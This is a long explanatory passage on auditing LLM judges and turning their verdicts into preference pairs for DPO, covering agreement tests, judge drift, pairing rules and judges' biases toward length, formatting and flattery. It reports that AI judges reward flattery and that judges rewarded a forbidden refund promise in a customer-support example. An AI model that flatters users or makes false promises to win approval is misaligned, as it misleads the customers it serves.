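Before using a judge, a developer may want to know whether it can replace a human labeller. The judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 75% may be poor on an easy task but excellent on one where people agree with each other only 70% of the time.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual people instead. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. Suppose three of the shop's support agents and the judge all label the same 100 pairs. The test then works as follows:

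1. Leave out one agent, Ana. For each pair, calculate how many of the other two agents agree with the judge and how many agree with Ana.
2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the judge. If the judge does better on 25 pairs, Ana does better on 15 and they tie on 60, the shares are 0.85 and 0.75, because ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ana's share to reflect the higher cost of human labels. With an allowance of 0.1, her share becomes 0.65. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher. Here the p-value is about 0.001, so the judge beats Ana.
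4. Repeat this for the other two agents, using a stricter standard of significance to allow for the number of tests.
5. Accept the judge if it beats at least half of the agents.

The allowance can determine the outcome. Without it, the p-value for Ana would be about 0.06 and the judge would not beat her. The developer should therefore set the allowance before looking at the results.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models with several prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed the test. This suggests that a suitable judge often exists, although a developer who picks one at random may still get a bad one. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cautions that the test becomes unreliable when people often disagree with each other.

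Passing also means only that the judge agrees with people as well as another person would. If two of the three agents preferred Answer B, a judge that chose B would score much higher than an agent who correctly applied the 30-day limit.

### When reviewers label different pairs

Large labelling projects often have many people label a few items each. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each. With so little data per person, the individual significance tests had almost no chance of detecting a difference, so the researchers reported only how often the judge matched or beat the person left out.

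Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, designed a test for this situation. It needs at least three human labels for each item, but different people can label different items. The test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then measures how well the labels agree before and after replacing one of the three with the judge's label. It repeats this many times with new samples. The judge passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples.

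By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If agreement among people is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, disagreement is 0.40 and the judge may add at most 0.04. With enough items, the test has at most a 5% chance of accepting a judge that exceeds this limit. In simulations with known correct labels, this test made more correct decisions than the earlier one, and about 100 items were often enough.

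Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets, 11 of which the earlier tests could not handle. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. This rose to 47% when the researchers chose the best prompting technique for each judge. Both rates are much lower than the earlier nine datasets out of ten, partly because they count every judge, while the earlier figure counted a dataset if any judge passed. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because people then agree too little to give a judge a shared view to reproduce.

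A developer can also claim less when few tasks have been labelled by more than one person. In *Auto-Features* (2026), which labels features in car adverts, only 108 tasks had labels from two people, while the model relabelled 1,301. The model agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.68 against 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale). *Auto-Features* claimed only that the model was as reliable as one additional person, which seems about right for the evidence.

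### When a judge goes out of date

A judge that passes today may do worse after the policy improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and a judge had to pick the correct one in both orders. On mathematics questions, all nine combinations of judge model and training method lost 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points of accuracy.

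Training the judges on the stronger models' answers made them 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than the outdated judges. The updated judges were still nearly as good on the older answers. Most judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points.

Jung and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They calibrated their thresholds on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from another, and the guarantee still held in over 90% of tests. But they divided the models at random, so the second group wasn't systematically stronger. Singh and colleagues tested the harder case, in which it is stronger. That case is closer to preference training, because each round of training is supposed to improve the policy.

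Their judges were specially trained on questions with definite answers, so a general model judging customer support might become unreliable more slowly. But the developer should still repeat the audit with fresh answers after each round of training, and whenever the shop adds a new kind of request. An audit of the old policy's answers gives little evidence of how the judge handles mistakes that the old policy never made.

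### Mistakes by human reviewers

Human reviewers get tired and misread guidelines, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They also get the hardest pairs if the developer escalates those on which the AI judges are least confident. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, an average of 81.5% of people chose the majority answer on pairs the judges declined to label, compared with 90.2% on pairs they labelled. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a larger difference when people and AI judges marked answers to riddles. Where two AI judges disagreed about accuracy, two people disagreed 27% of the time, which was 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. One reviewer's opinion is a poor gold label for an escalated pair, so the developer should ask at least two people and record their disagreements.

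Reviewers may also defer to the AI. People who see a computer's recommendation before deciding often accept it too easily, which psychologists call automation bias. Someone who has just approved 50 of the jury's verdicts may approve the next one without checking the order date. The simplest precaution is to hide the verdict, and the fact that it was unanimous, until the reviewer has chosen. Mixing a few pairs with known answers into each batch shows whether reviewers are still paying attention.

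Hiding the judges' verdict doesn't help if the reviewer also prefers fluent, sympathetic writing. A reviewer who doesn't know the return policy could easily choose Answer B unprompted. The reviewer needs to see the 30-day limit and the order date next to the two drafts, and should check the facts before considering the tone.

Reviewer mistakes can make an audit misleading even when its overall error rate looks right. Suppose 9% of the labels are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of them but also rejects 5% of the correct labels. The audit will still report an error rate of about 9%, but about half of the labels it flags will be correct. A developer who changes the rubric in response to those flags could make the labels worse.

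Studies have tested parts of this process separately. Li and colleagues had people settle disputed labels without telling them which judge had given which verdict. On 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs, the reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra 57 times and with JEV once. Miranda and colleagues tested mixtures of human and AI labels, and three of the studies tested passing uncertain cases to stronger models. None of the studies observed reviewers working through long batches of escalated customer messages, so they don't show how much fatigue or deference would affect the labels in practice.

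## Turning verdicts into training pairs

DPO and reward models learn from pairs of answers, so even carefully audited scores have to be turned into pairs before training. When the policy has written more than two answers to a message, the developer has to decide which ones to pair, and different choices can produce very different training sets from the same scores.

### One message, four answers

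Suppose the policy writes four answers to the customer with the kettle, and a jury scores them out of 10. Answers A and B are the same as before. Length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Answer | Content | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Sympathises at length and promises the forbidden refund | 150 | 9 |
| C | Explains kindly that the return period has ended and suggests selling the kettle | 75 | 8 |
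| A | Says in two sentences that the return period has ended | 35 | 6 |
| D | Explains how to descale a kettle | 60 | 3 |

Three common rules turn these scores into different pairs:

| Rule | Pairs (chosen over rejected) |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | B over D |
| Best against a random other | B over C, B over A or B over D |
| Every pair at least 2 points apart | B over A, B over D, C over A, C over D, A over D |

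Pairing the best answer with the worst gives one pair with a wide score gap, so a small scoring error would not reverse the label. But it discards A and C, the two answers that state the shop's rules correctly. The second rule has a one-in-three chance of producing a pair that prefers B to A, which teaches the policy to replace a correct refusal with a forbidden promise. It could also produce a pair that prefers B to C, although their scores are almost equal.

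Only the third rule includes the pair C over A, which teaches a kinder tone without a false promise. Three of the rule's five labels are clearly right. However, this message counts five times as much in training as a message with one pair. The five labels are also not independent. Each answer appears in three of the six possible pairs, so one badly wrong score can spoil several labels.

In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) had one model write an answer and revise it in response to another model's comments, which gave three versions per prompt. GPT-4o picked the best version, and the researchers paired it with each of the other two, which they marked as rejected. They used a single judge because juries' agreement with people varied too much between datasets. They left training a model on the pairs to future work, so we don't know whether the second pair helped.

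### How bad the rejected answer should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested pairing the best answer with the worst, using between 5 and 200 answers per prompt. The trained policies' results mostly fluctuated or fell as the number of answers grew, even though the best of 200 is usually better than the best of five.

To find out why, the researchers took 200 answers to each prompt and picked out seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings for each of four starting models, 84 policies in all. In most cases, the best pairing was a preferred answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win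 rate of 48.18% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. When the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.63%.

The policy seems to learn little from close pairs, and extreme pairs may be too easy. Training loss was lowest on the best-against-worst pairs, yet policies trained on them did worse on the test, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. Their practical rule is to choose the best of all the answers and reject the worst of five random ones. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule roughly approximates the position they found best for the rejected answer. Results still improved with more answers, up to a point. A developer with four or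 five answers per prompt is already close to this rule and can safely use best against worst, but rejecting the worst of hundreds is risky.

A score also doesn't show why an answer lost. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained models to update their factual knowledge and found that ordinary DPO left all three tested models worse than before the preference stage. With Qwen3, only 13% of the rejected answers were factually wrong, and the model's score fell by 0.359. With Gemma 4, 73% were wrong, and the score fell by 0.011. Three models are too few to confirm the pattern, but it makes sense because DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer. Training on B over A therefore also discourages A's true statement that the return period has ended.

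### From UltraFeedback to Olmo 3

Much of today's practice goes back to UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023. It contains four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of models. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used a similar pipeline with GPT-4o as the judge, pairing the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

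*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an attempt to update this pipeline for a later model from the institute. The developers replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the pool of models that wrote the answers. Neither change helped, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained on the previous model's preference data, probably because the newer models' answers were all fairly good and even a better judge had few useful differences to label. The developers then made sure that every set of answers included some from weaker models, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

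### Pairs without a judge

A developer can create a large difference in quality between two answers without scoring them. A strong model and a weak model answer the same prompt, and the strong model's answer automatically becomes the chosen one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this works because the policy learns from the difference between the answers, and reports that training can succeed even when the chosen answer is weak. *Olmo 3* used the method for part of its data, with chosen answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion.

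This rule keeps every prompt in the data, including those that both models answer equally well and those on which the small model happens to be right. The accuracy of the labels therefore depends on how often the larger model writes the better answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that size stopped tracking quality as the researchers added models from more families, so they went back to models with very different abilities.

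Removing the judge doesn't remove shortcuts either. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the Olmo 3 pairs favoured length, much like the pairs its GPT judge had labelled. In their chat data, the developers limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens. In the shop's case, a large model that doesn't know the 30-day limit might write a more convincing promise than a small one.

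### A 2026 pipeline in detail

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) documents the preference data for two Japanese open models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The developers built a separate dataset for each model as follows:

1. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, with some randomness.
2. A single judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. For safety prompts, it scored safety from 1 to 5.
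3. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If several tied for the top, the developers picked one at random. If several tied for the bottom, they used up to two, which could make two pairs.
4. For helpfulness, they kept a prompt only if its best answer scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety, the best answer had to score above 3 and the gap had to be at least 1.
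5. They dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Invented scores for three customer messages show what the fourth step removes:

| Message | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When does the shop open on Sunday? | 9, 9, 9, 8 | Dropped, because the gap is 1 |
| Can I return my kettle after 44 days? | 9, 8, 6, 3 | Passes |
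| Why do these three invoices disagree? | 5, 4, 3, 2 | Dropped, because the best score is 5 |

The minimum gap removes messages that the policy always answers well, and the minimum score removes those it always answers badly, leaving the ones it sometimes gets right. This is sensible, since the policy learns less from a pair of good answers or a pair of bad ones. But if all four drafts promised the kettle refund and the judge gave each a 9, the rule would drop that message as well. A mistake that the policy always makes and the judge never detects would produce no pairs, so training could not correct it.

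The kettle message passes the fourth step but fails the fifth, because B is 2.5 times as long as D. Olmo 3's rule would keep the pair, since the lengths differ by 90 tokens and its limit is 100. The length filter happens to remove a bad label here, but it would also have removed the pair if the long answer had been correct.

These rules appear to remove a lot of data, judging by the report's pair counts. On one set of mathematics prompts, the smaller model supplied 5,000 pairs at low or medium reasoning effort but only 874 at high effort. This is probably because its four answers were all correct more often when it reasoned more, though a limit on total length may also have excluded some pairs.

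The developers also used gpt-oss-120b to write most of the answers the models were trained to imitate in the previous stage. This creates a risk of preference leakage, though a smaller one than usual because the same policy wrote both answers in each pair.

Other developers handle ties differently. In its standard comparison, *BEACON* (2025) samples 16 answers per prompt and excludes a prompt only if a reward model gives all 16 the same score. This rule keeps nearly every prompt, including many whose best and worst answers barely differ.

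A second report from 2026, the *Index SLM Technical Report*, describes more than 100,000 pairs. The developers' own reward model scored the answers to writing tasks. For safety, the developers considered pairing refusals written by people with the model's own unsafe answers, but decided to have the model write the refusals too, following a special instruction. One advantage is that a refusal and an unsafe answer are less likely to differ in writing style when the same model writes both.

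### Human labels as examples for AI judges

None of these rules can tell whether the scores are right. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, put most of their effort into that problem. They gathered 40 million existing pairs, largely from public datasets, and worked out which labels to trust:

1. People checked an initial set of labels, using search engines and other tools where needed. These became the gold labels.
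2. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by AI judges and tested it on the gold labels.
3. They searched a pool of unchecked pairs for ones similar to those in the test. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight. When it was right, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, so a confidence of 0.9 meant only one.
4. Several AI judges labelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompts included similar pairs with human labels as examples.

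Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The researchers then filtered tens of millions more without further human work, using two reward models: the best one from the earlier rounds and one trained only on labels that people had checked. If the first model's ranking did not match a pair's existing label, AI judges gave a new verdict. The researchers kept a pair only if the second model's ranking also matched its original label, which left about 26 million pairs.

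In one round of curation, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts raised it by another 0.9. Human curation raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

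Human labelers also needed help. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 74.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included using search engines and other AI models.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them back, which raised their best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels were probably backwards, though the researchers didn't check them individually. They couldn't afford to label at this scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time, so today's judges might do better without human examples. Their filter also fails if both reward models favour warm answers, because it will then pass the label B over A.

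### Removing contradictions between judges

Unlike scores, direct comparisons may not put answers in order. A judge can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which leaves no best answer. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each question. It produced at least one such cycle on 64% of the programming questions and 38% of the mathematics questions.

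Combining judges' rankings can create a cycle even if each judge is consistent. Suppose three judges rank the answers X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 5–2, Y beats Z by 5–2, and Z beats X by 4–3. If the developer turned all three results into training pairs, training would push each answer up once and down once.

The researchers' method, PGED, adds up the judges' votes and looks for the order of answers that contradicts the fewest. Finding the best order is too slow for large sets, so PGED builds a good one step by step. If one answer beats all the remaining ones, PGED places it at the front, and if one loses to all of them, at the back. When neither exists, it takes the answer with the largest surplus of votes won over votes lost. In the example, that is X, with 8 won and 6 lost, followed by Y and then Z. PGED keeps the comparisons that fit this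 order and drops the rest, including Z's narrow win over X.

To test PGED on data selection, Hu and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Three small judges compared the answers, and the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to imitate the one PGED ranked first for each prompt. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original on four sets of test questions.

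| Answer used for training | AlpacaEval | LIMA | Koala | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.1% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Longest | 50.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 50.6% |
| First in PGED's order | 53.5% | 60.8% | 65.9% | 52.5% |

PGED did best on all four, but choosing the longest answer, with no judge, achieved about 60% of PGED's average gain over random choice. Some of the judges' apparent skill may therefore be a preference for length, or the grading may reward length.

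This experiment also used only the single best answer, so it doesn't show how well PGED would work for building preference pairs. A separate test, on picking the best of ten answers to a question, isolates the effect of removing cycles. Removing them raised the average score across five benchmarks from 54.87 to 56.98.

Hu and colleagues prove that their method, PGED, recovers the true order with high probability given enough judges who err independently and on fewer than half of the comparisons. Kohli's results make it doubtful that judges in real juries err independently. Also, if every judge ranks B first, PGED will too, because a shared preference creates no contradiction for it to remove.

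### Choosing which pairs to label

Each of these methods works on answers that judges have already compared. A developer could try to save money earlier through active selection, which means sending the judge only the most informative pairs.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection against random choice while training models with up to 7 billion parameters. The active method first picked the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write. Among those, it picked the pairs whose two answers had the largest gap in implicit reward, which DPO calculates from the policy's probabilities. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5, and both methods had the same labelling budget.

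Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's answers are varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from a random sample. If so, a developer would do better to use the extra computing time for more labels.

The exception was a small model, Gemma-2B, whose training sometimes went badly wrong. With the weakest judge and harmlessness prompts, the model's accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 12.4 points after random selection but only 0.4 after active selection. Results varied very widely between the random runs, so active selection seems to help by preventing occasional very bad runs. The researchers tested only one active method and no very large models.

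This is compatible with the Skywork results because the two projects selected pairs differently. Oh's experiments used the policy's own probabilities, while Liu and colleagues searched for pairs similar to those on which their reward model disagreed with people. If the shop's policy promises late refunds with high confidence, selecting by uncertainty might never pick out the kettle message, but a few labels from experienced agents would reveal the problem.

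### A telecom company's assistant

Snorkel AI, a vendor describing its own work, gives an account of a customer-support project at one of the largest telecommunications companies in the United States. The company had survey responses for only a small share of its assistant's conversations, and they leaned negative, so Snorkel AI built a judge to rate each of the assistant's past replies as poor, neutral or good.

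At first, the judge agreed with the company's experts 54.8% of the time. After the team clarified the guidelines and added examples over several rounds, agreement rose to 67.7%. The judge still disagreed with the experts on almost a third of replies, but the team then used its ratings to build preference pairs.

The team paired real replies that the judge had rated good or bad with replies of the opposite quality, which a language model wrote for the same message. This guarantees a clear difference within each pair and makes use of messages with only one recorded reply, but it excludes neutral replies. If most of the real replies were good, most of the rejected ones would be synthetic, and a model trained on the pairs could learn to recognise synthetic writing instead of poor service.

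The pairs trained a small reward model, which scores the assistant's replies as they appear so that the company can step in when one is poor. Snorkel AI does not describe using the pairs to train the assistant. It reports 81% accuracy at predicting satisfaction with individual replies, but gives no figures on whether, after the system was introduced, customers had more problems solved, contacted the company less often or became more satisfied.

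## Features of an answer that judges wrongly reward

However a developer builds preference pairs, each label depends on why the judges preferred one answer. Sometimes the reason is a shortcut, a feature that judges reward although it doesn't make the answer better. Researchers have tested judges for shortcuts such as length, lists and other formatting, flattery, a confident tone, jargon, vagueness and cited authority.

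### Changing one feature at a time

A judge that picks Answer B in the kettle case could be responding to its length, its warmth or its promise. Ordinary answers can't show which, because long answers also tend to be warmer and to contain more information. A counterfactual test changes one feature and keeps the content fixed. To test for length, the developer could pad the correct answer:

1. Record the judge's verdict on A and B in both orders.
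2. Rewrite A to about the length of B without adding facts, sympathy or offers. The padded version might restate the 30-day rule, count the days since the purchase and repeat the conclusion.
3. Have a person check that only the length has changed.
4. Ask the judge to compare the padded A with B. If the verdict flips to A, length was decisive. If B still wins, test its warmth and its promise in the same way.
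5. Repeat this for many messages and count the flips in each direction.

Suppose the judge picks the forbidden promise for 140 of 200 messages about late refunds. After the correct answer is padded, 60 of those verdicts flip to it, and 10 verdicts flip the other way. A preference for length wouldn't make the judge reject an answer for being longer, so the 10 are probably random variation, and about as many of the 60 may be too. The net effect of length is 50 verdicts, or a quarter of the messages. The judge still picks the forbidden promise 90 times, so length explains only part of the problem.

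The developer can also have the judge compare the padded answer directly with the original. Both answers have the same content, so a good judge should call a tie or prefer the shorter one. Showing the same pairs to people gives a baseline.

A language model can do the rewriting, but it may also change the wording in other ways. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by rewriting each answer twice. To test the effect of length, for example, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. The models under test compared the two rewrites, so the effects of GPT-4o's style should largely cancel out.

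### Where models and people differ

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and collected three human verdicts on each pair of answers. They compared the human verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Across all five features, the models contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time.

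The reward models chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose vague answers, which touch on many topics without explaining any, about 61% of the time, well above the human rate. The human verdicts on vagueness are weaker evidence than the others because they came from three of the paper's authors. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

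The AI judges favoured flattery more than people or the reward models did. They chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time and the reward models slightly less often than people. The reward models chose the more structured answer, such as one with lists, 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, got a different result for formatting. He showed five judges the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time, close to the human rate. But Soumik was one of the two people, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs. The larger human sample in *Flattery,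 Fluff, and Fog* deserves more weight, though its rewrites may have improved the organisation of the answers as well as their formatting.

Soumik also tested length in two ways. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other without adding facts. In 25 others, he cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was more complete. The preference scores below run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference and a positive score means the judge favours the longer or formatted answer.

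| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for Markdown | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 | 100% |

All five judges recognised a more complete answer, but only three also rewarded padding. A jury that included Claude Sonnet 4 might therefore correct some errors about length, but it would probably still favour Markdown.

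Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between an answer's length and the judges' verdicts. Across 21 judges, including models from early 2026, the correlation on MT-Bench never exceeded 0.011. They think judges' preference for length has become a much smaller practical problem, but they caution that they used only one prompt and one measure. They also compared ordinary answers, whose other differences could hide a preference for padding.

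A correlation so close to zero is also surprising. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how well length alone predicts people's choices, and found a score of 0.62 for MT-Bench, on a scale where about 0.5 means no predictive power. Judges that often agree with people should show some of the same relationship. A counterfactual test of the newest judges would be more convincing.

### When a feature makes the wrong answer win

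A preference between two versions of the same answer matters most when the drafts are close in quality. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a feature could also make a worse answer win. Their 2026 taxonomy covers 12 biases in four groups:

- Superficial quality: length, attractive formatting, flattery, confident tone, emotional tone, specific-sounding detail and cited authority.
- Context: a claim that most people prefer one answer, or a phrase that makes the second answer look like a correction of the first.
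- Presentation: the order of the answers.
- Diversity: the stated gender or race of the writer.

The test of superficial features started with pairs of answers that people had labelled. A model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. For example, it might add "undoubtedly" to a false claim or cite an invented book. The table shows how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong after these edits.

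| Judge | Length | Formatting | Flattery | Confident tone | Specific detail | Cited authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 9.0% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 12.9% |

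Length and formatting did the most damage, and invented authority did surprisingly little. Qwen3-8B did worst on every feature.

These rates make the stronger judges look worse than they are, because some verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2 percentage points on 4,504 pairs. Qwen3-8B changed 766 from right to wrong and 303 from wrong to right, a net loss of 10 points. Much of the change for Claude could be random variation or a side effect of the rewriting, although Zhou and colleagues describe even strong judges as highly susceptible to several biases.

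The benchmark may also miss some of the judges' errors. The researchers kept only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice matched the original human label, to make sure that the better answer was still better after rewriting. This filter would also remove pairs in which the added feature led Gemini to choose the worse answer, and other judges may make the same mistake. Two human experts checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 97% kept their original order of quality.

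Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often the same changes mislead people, so the table's figures for confident tone and authority in current judges cannot be compared with a human rate on this benchmark. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of human and AI judges did find weaknesses involving cited authority and formatting.

### When longer is better

Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Their analysis, summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), divided an answer's appeal into the amount of information it carries and a part that doesn't depend on length. Their argument fits Soumik's finding that all five judges usually chose the complete answer over the cut one.

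Formatting can also make an answer better. Soumik found that the preference for Markdown was strongest for mathematics, factual questions and programming, and weakest for creative writing. Numbered steps make instructions for descaling a kettle easier to follow, but they add nothing to a two-sentence refusal, and a judge that rewards them there is using a shortcut.

In the kettle case, Answer C is more than twice as long as Answer A because it explains the refusal kindly and suggests selling the kettle. A judge that prefers C may be right. If it also prefers a padded version of A to the original, though the padding adds no help, it is rewarding length itself.

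Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how well length predicts human labels. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, so a judge could score well there just by favouring shorter answers. A developer should compare a judge's accuracy with that of this rule before concluding that the judge's choices reflect quality.

### Why judges from different companies share preferences

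Judges may favour long, well-formatted and confident answers because developers train their models on similar web text, in which writing with those features may often be good. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges acquire stylistic preferences from this training, but they didn't test it.

The evidence that preference labels have an influence is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which all four of their reward models had learned from. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the altered pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models may therefore have learned a much stronger preference from a modest pattern in the labels.

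This explanation works best for lists and jargon. For length, vagueness and flattery, the training labels correlated with the feature much as people's verdicts on the altered pairs did, so the labels don't clearly explain why the models differed from people. The reward models were also all trained on the same collection of labels, and the study didn't examine the data behind the three commercial judges.

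A third possible cause is that developers train their models on answers and verdicts from other developers' models. This is common; the Japanese models, for example, were trained to imitate answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It could plausibly spread a preference for long or formatted answers from one company's models to another's, but none of these experiments tested that.

The preferences also aren't universal. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter answers, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral on formatting.

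### Prompts and length corrections

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length or formatting. Soumik recommends this for formatting but didn't test it. Among the prompts he did test, asking judges to reason step by step lowered the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But none of the prompts reduced the preference for padding in every judge.

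Soumik ran a prompt that combined reasoning with a rubric in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also moved Claude's preference on the padding test from −0.12 to 0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to 0.28. A developer who measured only agreement with people would have missed these shifts. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which a padded answer may appear to have.

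Converting both drafts to plain text before judging them is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore formatting, because it doesn't rely on the judge to comply, but it also removes any real benefit of a list.

Length is harder to remove, so developers sometimes correct for it afterwards. A simple correction starts from this model of the judge's choice:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{judge picks B})}{P(\text{judge picks A})} = q + b\,(L_B - L_A)$$

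To correct for a judge's preference for longer answers, the developer estimates from many verdicts how much advantage the judge gives to each extra token. The developer then removes the effect of length and uses the remaining preference to choose the winner. AlpacaEval 2 applies a similar correction to a model's overall win rate.

Suppose b is 0.01 and the judge gives B an 82% chance of beating A. The log-odds are 1.5, and B is 115 tokens longer, so q is 1.5 − 1.15, or 0.35. B's corrected chance is still 59% because the judge also rewards its warmth or its promise, so the label stays wrong. Now suppose the judge gives C, the kinder refusal, a 57% chance of beating A. C is 40 tokens longer, so its corrected chance is only about 47%, and the label wrongly switches to A.

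This happens because ordinary verdicts mix the value of extra words with the value of extra information. A developer could instead estimate b from padded pairs, where the extra words add no information. If that gave 0.005, C would keep a narrow lead over A, at 52%. B would still win, so the shop would still need a separate check for false promises.

Some judges' internal activations may hold more accurate information than their verdicts reflect. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where 50 judges averaged 45.6% accuracy, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on each judge's activations. The classifiers averaged 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The method requires human labels and access to the judge's internals, and it helped very little on tests where length was a poor guide to the human labels.

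### Training judges on altered pairs

Developers can also retrain a judge to stop relying on a shortcut, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their reward models. They found training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed the same, so the new pair taught the model that adding the feature didn't make the rejected answer better. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

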